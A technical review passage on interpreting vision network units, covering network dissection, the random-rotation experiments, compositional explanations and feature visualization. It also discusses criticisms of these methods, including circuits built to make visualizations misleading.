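Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a unit will score poorly if it responds consistently to something Broden has no label for, even if people would find the unit easy to interpret. A low count can therefore mean that a layer's axes are hard to interpret or that Broden has too few labels. Missing labels also affect the scores of rotated directions, though not necessarily to the same extent.

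*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports that network dissection's results also depend heavily on the choice of images. It compares labels based on ADE20k with labels based on Pascal, both of which are part of Broden.

One remedy is to replace human annotations with those of a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, first tested this on ADE20k, where they could compare the results with human annotations. For the top activation range of a scene classifier, the average IoU was 0.079 with the segmentation model's annotations and 0.070 with the human ones. In this range, the two sets gave the same concepts only 56% of the time, partly because of near-synonyms such as "CD player" and "video player".

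Another test used a network trained to recognise bird species. When its units were scored against human-annotated ADE20k scenes, the best labels included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, although the network's training data contained no pool tables. The test was repeated with images of birds and a vocabulary of species, colours and body parts. On average, 100 participants rated the relevance of these labels at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the ADE20k labels. A misleading label can therefore have a high IoU if the labelled images are unlike those the network learned from.

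Users can also add missing words to the vocabulary. One unit in the scene classifier had labels such as "trade name" and "brand name" until La Rosa and Gilpin added terms for shops and shop windows, which gave a higher IoU. The search keeps a new term only if it fits the unit better than the existing ones, but each added term makes it more likely that the unit will match something. A fair comparison between units and other directions would need to use the same vocabulary for both.

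### More than one concept per unit

Network dissection gives each unit at most one label, so it measures how concentrated the unit's strongest activations are on a single concept. If a direction's mask were spread equally over 20 objects, each covering as many pixels as the mask, it would have an IoU of about 0.026 with each object and match none of them, even though all its strong activations lie on objects labelled in Broden. This affects any comparison with rotated axes, because a rotated axis mixes many units and may respond to many concepts.

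Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method to logical formulas that combine Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For each unit, they looked for the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the unit's mask. There are too many formulas to try every one, so they used beam search, which starts with the 10 best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the 10 best results and repeats.

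"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas of concepts to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to 10 concepts. For one unit, network dissection gave the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that also included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields had an IoU of 0.17. The original label was misleadingly narrow, since the unit responds to sports fields in general.

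Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units and their formulas by eye. They judged that 88 (69%) responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic. Fifty of the 88 had formulas whose words were related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 10 detected a restricted version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. The remaining 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated, although the images had something in common. For example, "cradle or bus or fire escape" described a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. This unit might have seemed polysemantic from its formula alone.

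The rise in IoU is weaker evidence than these examples. Allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best score, because the search can still choose the shorter ones. The same search would raise the scores of random directions too, so the improvement alone does not show that the units' axes are special.

Beam search can also miss the best formula, because a concept that scores poorly alone may be useful in combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length, and used it to check formulas of up to three concepts. On Broden, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of the units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The scores were usually close. Among the ResNet-18 units with different formulas, the average IoU was 0.073 for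 beam search and 0.077 for the optimal search. But formulas with similar scores can mean different things. For one unit, beam search gave "(table or sink) and white", with an IoU of 0.036. The optimal formula, "(white and table) or sink", had an IoU of 0.040 and includes sinks of any colour.

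## The rotation experiment in network dissection

Szegedy and colleagues had compared units with random directions by eye. In 2017, Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison using network dissection, counting how many concepts a layer's axes matched before and after a rotation.

### The two hypotheses

Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for why many units match a human concept. The first is that almost any direction in activation space matches one, in which case labels for single units would reveal little about how the network works. The second is that such matches might be unusual, and units have them because training converges on a special basis that assigns the separate factors behind an image to separate units. They treated the first explanation as the default because the 2013 finding supported it.

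Rotating the layer can help distinguish the hypotheses. If concepts appear in most directions, the rotation may change which concepts the units match, for example replacing a lamp detector with a bed detector, but the number of concepts matched should stay about the same. That number should fall if training has found a special basis.

### A complete random rotation

The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues rotated its last convolutional layer, conv5, which has 256 units.

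The random rotation came from a 256-by-256 matrix A of normally distributed random numbers. The Gram–Schmidt procedure scales the first column of A to length one, removes from the second column the part that lies along the first, scales what is left to length one, and continues in the same way through the remaining columns. This factorises A as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one, and R is a triangular matrix that records the adjustments. Q is a uniformly random member of SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space, so every direction is equally likely to become an axis.

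If f(x) is the layer's response to an image, the rotated response is Qf(x). Each new axis has its own activation map, a weighted sum of the 256 original maps. Bau and colleagues scored these maps as if they came from units and counted the unique detectors.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. This is consistent with the special-basis hypothesis and contradicts the prediction that the number of unique detectors would stay the same.

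The 2017 paper gives this figure without a spread over different rotations. In slides for a university seminar, Thomas Crosley and Wonjoon Goo argued that the result depends on the rotation drawn and that the experiment needed repeating. They also noted that some large rotations leave the count unchanged, such as a 90-degree turn that exchanges two axes. This is nearly right, although one of the two axes also changes sign, which can eliminate a detector. But a random rotation of 256 axes has a negligible chance of being close to a mere exchange of axes. A single rotation also tests 256 random directions at once, so the count is unlikely to vary wildly between draws.

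In the longer version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on two further AlexNets, one trained on scenes from Places365 and one on objects from ImageNet, applying a complete rotation ten times. The number of unique detectors fell significantly in both networks. It fell further in the Places365 network, which they attribute to that network having more detectors before rotation.

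### Partial rotations

Bau and colleagues also applied only part of the rotation Q to the layer. Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space turns 128 mutually perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. A Schur decomposition of Q finds these planes and angles. Multiplying every angle by a number α between 0 and 1 gives the partial rotation Q^α, which leaves the layer unchanged at α = 0 and equals Q at α = 1. As α increases, Q^α follows the shortest path from no rotation to Q.

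The number of unique detectors declined as α grew. The decline should be gradual, because each axis gradually loses weight on its original unit as it rotates. The angles of a large random rotation are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so the average weight that a partly rotated axis keeps on its original unit is close to sin(πα)/(πα). The other 255 units share the rest of the axis's length.

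| α | Average weight on the original unit | Typical size of the weight on each other unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

At α = 0.4, an axis still weights its original unit almost 20 times as heavily as a typical other unit, so the axis may well match the same concept as that unit. At α = 1, the original unit has no more weight than any other.

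The decline shows that the unit axes match more concepts than the other axes along this path, but not that they match more than every nearby alternative. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs of axes, and each pair offers an independent way to begin a rotation. A random path mixes all of these turns, so it could easily miss a particular combination that raises the count.

### The same test in other networks

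Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50. The second was a ResNet-50 that they trained without the ReLU on its block outputs, and it reached 76.1% accuracy. The third was a comparable ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function on its block outputs. They rotated the layer by increasing amounts and measured the share of units that matched a concept.

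The share fell in the standard ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed about constant in the modified ResNet-50, but rose in a convolutional layer inside one of that network's blocks. It also rose in the ConvNeXt. The advantage of units over random directions is therefore not a general property of trained vision networks.

The modified ResNet-50 is the more informative of the two exceptions, since ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer detectors before rotation, so the number had less room to fall. That could help to explain a number that stayed flat, but not the rise in ConvNeXt, where random mixtures of units matched Broden's concepts somewhat better than the units themselves.

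### Why accuracy stays the same

The rotated layer classifies images exactly as well as the original, because the rest of the network can first undo the rotation by applying Qᵀ, the inverse of Q. Two layers can therefore be equally useful for classification but differ fivefold in the number of concepts their axes match. Bau and colleagues infer that discriminative power (how well a layer's activations separate the classes) neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it.

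However, a network that reverses the rotation still contains the original units, because its first step recovers them exactly and all later steps work on the original axes. The argument proves that the upper layers can extract the same information from rotated activations, but it does not show whether they would do so if trained on such activations directly.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with an AlexNet trained on Places365. They froze the network up to pool5, the pooled output of conv5, and retrained the three layers above from new random weights. They left pool5 unchanged in one version and applied a random rotation to it in the other. The network's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

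The small difference is expected from the architecture. The next layer starts by forming weighted sums of the pooled activations, so if weights W suit the original axes, WQᵀ suits the rotated ones equally well. Later layers can't undo a rotation placed just before an activation function, but in this test the rotation came after conv5 had applied its ReLU along the original axes. The upper layers evidently don't need interpretable axes in their input, but the layers below may still have relied on the standard basis to compute that input.

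Adding batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised the Places205 network's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced its number of detectors. As in the rotation experiment, the number of detectors fell without a loss of accuracy, but here nobody rotated the layer by hand. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns, but they did not test this explanation.

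### How the 2013 and 2017 results can both hold

Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images that activated each direction most strongly. Network dissection uses the top 0.5% of positions across all of Broden. A random direction can look coherent by the first standard and fail the second. The idealised example below shows how, using illustrative numbers that do not come from AlexNet.

Suppose each of 256 units detects one concept, each concept covers 0.3% of positions, and no two units fire at the same position. Where its concept is present, a unit's activation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. Elsewhere, the unit has only faint background activity.

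A random direction of length one gives the 256 units weights of typical size 1/16, or about 0.06. The largest positive weight is usually near 0.18, the next near 0.16, and the two after that near 0.14. Suppose the largest belongs to the lamp unit and the next to the bed unit. Since only one unit fires at a time, the projection at a lamp is 0.18 times the lamp unit's activation, and can reach 1.8. The projection can reach only 1.6 at a bed, and less for every other concept.

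Any projection above 1.6 must therefore come from a lamp. The lamp unit produces one whenever its activation exceeds about 8.9, which happens in 11% of lamp images. If the collection includes 100 lamps, roughly the top 11 images for this random direction all show lamps. An observer who saw the top ten would reasonably call it a lamp direction.

Lamps, however, make up less than a quarter of the mask. To cover 0.5% of positions, the threshold has to drop to a projection of about 1.1, and at that level around ten concepts contribute to the mask. More than half of all lamp positions fall outside it, and its IoU with "lamp" is about 0.17. The lamp unit's own mask contains every lamp and some background, so its IoU is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

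A score of 0.17 would still pass the cut-off of 0.04. But real units rarely score near 0.6, and many detectors are not far above the cut-off. If a unit with an IoU of 0.1 lost the same proportion of its score, it would fall to 0.03 and no longer count as a detector. So a rotation could remove most of a layer's detectors even if many random directions in that layer produce coherent rows of images.

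For example, Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's conv5 and picked the new axis that best matched "head". Its top images look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best head unit. For most of the five concepts they display, the original units' top images also look better than those of the rotated axes.

The rotation experiment is compatible with the 2013 observation that random directions have coherent top images. But it shows that units and random directions can be distinguished in the AlexNet layers that Bau and Zhou's group rotated, contrary to the 2013 study's conclusion.

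### What the count can exaggerate

The score counts concepts above an IoU cut-off of 0.04, so an 80% fall in unique detectors doesn't mean that interpretability fell by 80%. The size of the fall depends on how many units have scores close to the cut-off. If every detector in a layer had an IoU of 0.05 and a rotation lowered all of them to 0.039, the count would drop to zero although the scores had fallen by only 22%. The ranking of networks stays the same at other cut-offs, but the size of the gap between a layer and its rotated version could still differ.

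The count also includes each label only once, even if several units share it. In the idealised layer above, each unit has its own concept, so there are 256 unique detectors. After a rotation, each new axis has a random best match among the concepts, and some concepts are the best match for several axes. About 63% of the concepts would be the best match for at least one axis, so the number of unique detectors would fall to about 162 even if every rotated axis still passed the cut-off. Real units often share labels before any rotation, so the effect in AlexNet should be smaller.

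The choice of labels could also bias the comparison. Each rotated axis is a mixture of units, and because each direction gets only one label, an axis that represents a systematic mixture of concepts gets no credit for it. But Bau and colleagues did not choose the labels to fit AlexNet's units, and units can also get no credit for concepts they detect. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of the corner of a room, which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than Broden's categories.

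The activation threshold may also matter, since looser thresholds favour generic labels such as colours. Zhou and colleagues found two units that matched paintings and horses at the usual 0.5% threshold, but both matched "brown" at a looser one. If units lose distinctive labels at looser thresholds, their advantage over rotated axes might shrink. The published comparison uses only the 0.5% threshold.

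### Beating random directions and being the best basis

Apart from these objections to the size of the gap, a random rotation is a weak comparison. It mixes every unit into every new axis. The largest weight in a typical new axis is around 0.18, so the axis lies about 80 degrees from even the nearest unit. The experiment thus compares the units with directions almost perpendicular to all of them.

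Units could match a network's features much better than random axes do without being the directions it uses for them. Suppose every feature lay midway between two units, with a weight of 0.71 on each. Each unit would then be 45 degrees from its nearest feature, compared with about 80 degrees for a typical random axis. Rotating the units' axes by 45 degrees in the right planes would match the features even better.

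On their project page, Bau and colleagues write that networks "do appear to learn axis-aligned decompositions". The experiment supports the weaker claim that concepts align more closely with the units than with random axes. In the paper, they more cautiously describe the result as consistent with a partially disentangled representation, which separates some of the factors behind an image into different units.

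Crosley and Goo applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, to individual concepts. One unit dominated this direction for images of birds, but for images of trains it was a combination of many units, none of which stood out. This suggests that some concepts may line up with a single unit while others do not. However, they tried very few concepts, and the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that best detects a concept.

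A stronger test is to search for a better rotation. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, did this without labels. They reasoned that an image patch usually shows only one of many possible objects, so in a good basis only a few axes should respond strongly at each position. Their algorithm starts from the unit axes and adjusts a rotation to make the responses sparse in this way. It also penalises axes that hardly ever respond, because an axis that never responds is sparse but useless.

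They then labelled the new axes by network dissection and scored them on held-out images. To avoid a fixed cut-off, they used two totals, the sum of the IoUs of all the axes and the sum of only the best IoU for each concept. The learned axes scored higher than the units on both totals in a ResNet-18 and an AlexNet trained on scenes, and in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, they scored higher on the first total and about the same on the second.

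This comparison is also flawed, because Doumanoglou and colleagues thresholded the units at the top 0.5% but let the algorithm choose the thresholds for the learned axes. Larger masks can reach a higher IoU, so some of the gain may come from the thresholds rather than the directions. The result also depended on the search's penalty on silent axes. In both networks where they tried removing it, the learned basis had a lower sum of IoUs than the units.

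Even with these reservations, the result shows how the standard basis can be better than a random one without being the best available. The learned basis is a rotation of the layer, so by Bau and colleagues' argument it keeps the same discriminative power. Because the search began at the unit axes, it may have ended fairly close to them, which would fit a layer whose features lie near the unit axes but not on them.

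Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from the concepts. For each concept, they found the single unit whose mask matched it best, then used Broden's labels to learn a weighted combination of all the units' masks. On held-out images the combinations did better on average, and for some colours they scored up to four times as high. In AlexNet's conv5, which has 256 units, performance peaked with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These combinations add up thresholded masks, so they are not quite directions in activation space, and their weights were fitted using the labels. But the best combinations for objects, parts and materials involve far fewer units than a random rotation does.

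## Feature visualization of units and of random directions

Network dissection and the inspection of top images both depend on existing photographs. Feature visualization instead constructs a new image that strongly activates a unit. Erhan and colleagues did this for small networks in 2009. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published what became the standard version for large classifiers and demonstrated it on GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), which won a 2014 ImageNet contest. The method works for any direction in activation space, so they could also try it on random directions.

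### Gradient ascent on an image

The network's weights stay fixed, and the pixels are the variables. For a unit k with activation a_k(x) on image x, the aim is to find

x* = argmax_x a_k(x)

No formula gives this image directly. The algorithm starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which gives the change in activation for a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

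x ← x + η ∂a_k(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. Suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, and the unit computes 2p − q. The gradient is (2, −1). A step with η = 0.1 moves the image from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation from 0.5 to 1. In a real network, the gradient changes from step to step. The search may also end at a local maximum instead of the highest one, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out.

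The same procedure can maximise other quantities. Let h_p be the vector of all unit activations at position p in a layer, and h_{p,k} the activation of unit k there.

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Unit k at one position | h_{p,k} |
| Unit k over its whole map (a channel) | the sum of h_{p,k} over all positions |
| A whole layer ("DeepDream") | the sum of h_{p,k}² over all positions and units |
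| A class | the class's score before the final conversion to probabilities |
| A direction v at one position | h_p · v |

Most of the images in the 2017 article use the channel objective. The layer objective sums the squared lengths of the activation vectors. A rotation does not change these lengths, so this objective cannot provide evidence about the axes. The last objective can be used for both units and random directions.

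The dot product h_p · v has a weakness, because a long activation vector can score highly even if it points somewhat away from v. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) therefore multiplies it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

(h_p · v)^(n+1) / (‖h_p‖ ‖v‖)^n

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) weights two units equally. The activation pattern (10, 0) has a dot product of 7.1 with v, while (4, 4) has a dot product of 5.7, even though it points exactly along v. Multiplying each dot product by the pattern's cosine similarity to v (n = 1) gives scores of 5.0 and 5.7, so the pattern that excites both units now scores higher.

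Constructing an image by gradient ascent can separate what excites a unit from what merely appears alongside it in photographs. If dogs usually stand on grass, the top photographs for a dog unit will contain grass, but gradient ascent should add grass only if it raises the activation. Olah and colleagues also valued the method's flexibility, since a researcher can use it to see how an image would have to change to excite a second unit as well.

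### High-frequency noise and its remedies

Plain gradient ascent rarely gives a recognisable picture. It produces an image dominated by fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) attributes this to the objective, which does nothing to keep the image close to real ones.

Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why the patterns are so fine, but thought strided convolutions and pooling were an important part of the explanation. A strided filter moves more than one pixel at a time. If it is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel in a row twice and the others once. The pixels covered twice tend to receive larger gradients, so each update adds a checkerboard pattern to the image.

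One remedy is to penalise fine detail by maximising a_k(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures the roughness of the image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which are sharp changes too. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem.

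Another remedy is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step. A fine pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel, but an ear still looks like an ear. Olah and colleagues used small changes: they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

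A learned prior restricts the search more strongly. The researcher trains a second network to generate realistic images and searches only among its outputs. *DEXTER* (2025) does this with a text-to-image model, adjusting the words after "A picture of a" until the resulting images activate the chosen units. Learned priors give the most realistic pictures, but researchers then have difficulty telling which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

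The main technical contribution of the 2017 article is a change in how the algorithm represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. In photographs, the low frequencies carry far more energy. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and rescaled them so that all frequencies had equal energy. They also removed the correlations between colours, which they had measured in the training images. In these coordinates, a step of a given size changes broad shapes much more than fine detail.

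This change of coordinates affects the path of the search, and so which local maximum it reaches, but not which images are maxima. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also restricts the result. They used it for most of their images, together with the random shifts and rotations, and ran 2,560 steps per image.

### Several images for one unit

Gradient ascent usually gives one extreme example, which can mislead if the unit responds to several things. For one unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the image had two eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, adding a term that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs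 that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon similar to fur in texture and colour.

The diversity term comes from work on artistic style. For each image, one computes the Gram matrix G, whose entry for units i and j is

G_{i,j} = Σ_p h_{p,i} h_{p,j}

This entry is large if the two units are active at the same positions. The diversity term compares the Gram matrices of every pair of images a and b, after writing each matrix as one long vector:

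C_diversity = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

The fraction is 1 if the two matrices are proportional, so maximising C_diversity makes the images less similar. For example, suppose a layer has two units and two positions, and an image excites the first unit on the left and the second on the right. Swapping left and right leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the fraction stays at 1. If both units are instead active on the left, the fraction falls to 0.71. The term therefore favours new combinations of features over new arrangements of the same ones.

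Olah and colleagues report that pushing the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, or makes the images differ in unnatural ways. Images for a ball unit mixed different types of ball instead of showing a football in one and a golf ball in another.

### The 2017 statement about random directions

Olah and colleagues asked whether to expect units to be more interpretable than other directions. They cited the 2013 result and network dissection, and said their own experience was broadly consistent with both. They wrote that random directions "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than basis directions".

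They gave no number for either rate and did not state how many random directions they tried, who judged the images or what counted as interpretable. They illustrated the point with photographs and optimised images for several random directions, which, according to the caption, they hand-picked for interpretability. Like the rows of images from 2013, the figure shows that some random directions look meaningful, but not how many do.

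The statement agrees better with network dissection than with the conclusion that Szegedy and colleagues drew in 2013. It is also partly independent evidence, because it concerns a different network and relies on people's impressions of images instead of a fixed list of concepts. Olah and colleagues had seen many units, having visualised every channel of GoogLeNet for an appendix. But the statement is still an informed impression rather than a measurement, because it comes without a count or a protocol.

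### A unit for cats, foxes and cars

The same article contains evidence against treating units as the natural parts of a network. Images optimised to activate unit 55 in the layer "mixed4e" showed cats, foxes and car bodies. These images alone are weak evidence, because the diversity term can add unrelated details. However, photographs that activate the unit show the same mixture. Olah and colleagues concluded that units are not necessarily the right parts for understanding a network.

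A polysemantic unit can still be more selective than a random mixture, so this example does not contradict their statement about random directions. It is a reason to look for directions that separate the cats from the cars, which neither the unit nor a random direction does.

They also found meaningful directions by adding units together. Visualizing the sum of a unit for black and white and a unit for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. The sum lies 45 degrees from each unit's axis, so a direction can be meaningful without lying near an axis. However, we would expect this image if the two units represented separate features and the image had to activate both. The example supports combining units, but it does not suggest that the two units were a poor choice of axes.

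Choosing which combinations to study is harder. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and did not know whether particularly meaningful ones exist. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* derives its directions from the network's responses to photographs. It records the activation vector at one random position in each of a million images, arranges the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, and averages those in each cell of a grid. Feature visualization then turns each average into a picture. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, neighbouring cells show animal heads, fur, legs and the ground beneath them.

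The atlas article compares units to letters and common combinations of units to words, which reveal more than letters do about what a language can express. The analogy does not settle whether the unit axes are special. Words carry the meaning in English, but the alphabet is still a special way to divide words into parts, and random mixtures of letters would not work as well.

### Networks that produce false visualizations

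Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough criticism of feature visualization in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first built networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to its response to photographs.

Their "fooling circuit" combines a unit F, which responds to feathers, with a unit D, which responds to doughnuts. A small added network E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. The circuit then computes

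B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F + kE − k)
A = B + C

where k is a large constant. Suppose k is 100, D is 3 and F is 8. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 8, so the new unit A has the same activation as the feather unit. During feature visualization, B is 3 and C is 0, so A follows the doughnut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs.

E classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1. This let them swap the units' visualizations at will, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a further change, they made a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*.

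In a second construction, which needs no separate detector, Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each of 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 and set its threshold so high that no photograph activated it. Optimised images excite units far more strongly, so these images did activate the term, and all 512 visualizations became nearly identical. The network's accuracy did not change.

Someone has to tamper with a network to produce these effects, so they do not show that visualizations of ordinary networks are false. They matter most for an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. But both constructions exploit the fact that optimised images are easy to tell from photographs and produce unusually large activations, which is also true in ordinary networks.

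### How ordinary networks process the images

Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They made ten visualizations for each of ten classes and measured how similar their activations were to those for photographs in every layer. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and not their sizes. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

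The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a visualization of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The score rose only in the last third.

The visualizations look unusual, but an ordinary change in the type of photograph is not enough to explain this result. Geirhos and colleagues measured the similarity between photographs from NINCO, which show objects from none of ImageNet's classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

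This is serious evidence against the claim that visualizations show how a network processes photographs, but it covers only class units in the last layer, which Geirhos and colleagues chose because their correct meaning is known. The 2017 comparison concerned hidden layers. An image optimised for a hidden unit passes through fewer layers, so the discrepancy there may differ in size.

### What a maximum can reveal about a function

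Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization can be guaranteed to be informative. They treated a unit as a function f from images to numbers and supposed that the method works perfectly, giving the images with the highest and lowest activations and both activation values. They then asked whether a person could use this information to predict f for a new image.

Guessing halfway between a unit's minimum and maximum activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using the visualizations guarantees a smaller error. The proof uses two functions with the same maximum and minimum. For example, suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and both functions are 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. One stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then rises to 1. The other rises to 1 by 0.5 and stays there.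 At 0.5 they differ by the whole range, so any prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. For a unit whose optimal image is a cat, the two functions might correspond to responding to almost any cat and responding only to near copies of that image.

The guarantee fails even for the weaker task of predicting whether f is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Knowing that the function never decreases as its input grows does not help, and knowing that it is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, is enough only if it has one input. With two inputs p and q between 0 and 1, the functions p and 1 − q both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The weaker prediction can be guaranteed if the function is known to change slowly enough.

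These theorems describe the worst case, so a person could still be right about most units in a real network. Human participants have predicted activations from synthetic images at above-chance rates, though natural images helped them more. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces the misleading kind of function. They also note that the argument applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, since these too show only the top of the function's range. The theory is therefore no reason to prefer top photographs to optimised images.

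Geirhos and colleagues tested the prediction that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured the angle through which the gradient turned during the first steps from a strongly activating photograph. Units with straighter paths had higher interpretability scores in human tests, with a correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. Straightness over the whole path showed no relation to the scores, so they regard the result as preliminary.

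They advise using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including photographs. Olah and colleagues had used photographs to check their conclusions about fur and about unit 55.

### Newer methods and a test with known answers

Several later methods are designed to keep the images closer to photographs. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of every wave at its typical value in photographs and adjusts only the positions of the waves, so fine detail can't accumulate. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as they do for a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. A repetitive pattern produces too many high activations to match that distribution, so the algorithm avoids it.

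Görgün and colleagues made images of ImageNet classes and tested whether the network itself, and a separate model called CLIP that matches images with text, assigned them to the right class. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah and colleagues | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion, for classes only | 100% | 30% |
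| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Photographs | not reported | 69% |

The ResNet-50 assigned most of the images in the first row to a class other than the one they were meant to show, which supports the doubts about the older method. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images of hidden units as closer than MACO's to the photographs that excite those units.

A drawback for hidden units is that VITAL's pictures now depend on a search through photographs, because the method takes its reference images from the patches that excite the unit most. To limit the influence of things that just happen to appear in those patches, such as grass, Görgün and colleagues weighted each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit. They also adapted the method to directions that combine several units.

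Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a sample of natural-looking images. If p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) is the activation, they sample from a distribution proportional to

p(x) exp(βs(x))

With β = 1, each increase of 1 in activation multiplies an image's probability, relative to its natural frequency, by about 2.7. A larger β favours stronger activations but makes the images less natural. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images by a standard measure of difference. Zhou, Luo and colleagues use an image generator to draw the samples, and have tested the method on learned directions in DINOv3, a recent vision model. The formula applies equally to units and random directions.

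Visualizations of a classifier's hidden units are hard to check because the units have no agreed correct labels. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) instead used a model that predicts the activity of brain regions, because neuroscientists already know much about what those regions respond to. They optimised images for seven visual regions, using the same settings for each. From the early region V1 to the later V4, the images showed larger and more complex patterns, as expected. The images for a region that responds to faces drove its predicted activity about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. In this model, the method recovered the right kind of feature but exaggerated it far beyond its natural form.

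### Whether the doubts affect the comparison with random directions

The theorems apply to any function of an image, so they limit what one can learn about a random direction as much as about a unit. Comparing how often optimised images look interpretable could still reveal a difference between units and random directions, provided the images are misleading equally often for both.

The formulas used in feature visualization largely treat units and other directions in a layer alike. The penalties, random shifts and Fourier coordinates apply to the image and don't depend on the layer's axes. Rotating the layer by Q also leaves the diversity term unchanged, because each Gram matrix G becomes QGQᵀ and the cosine between any two of them stays the same.

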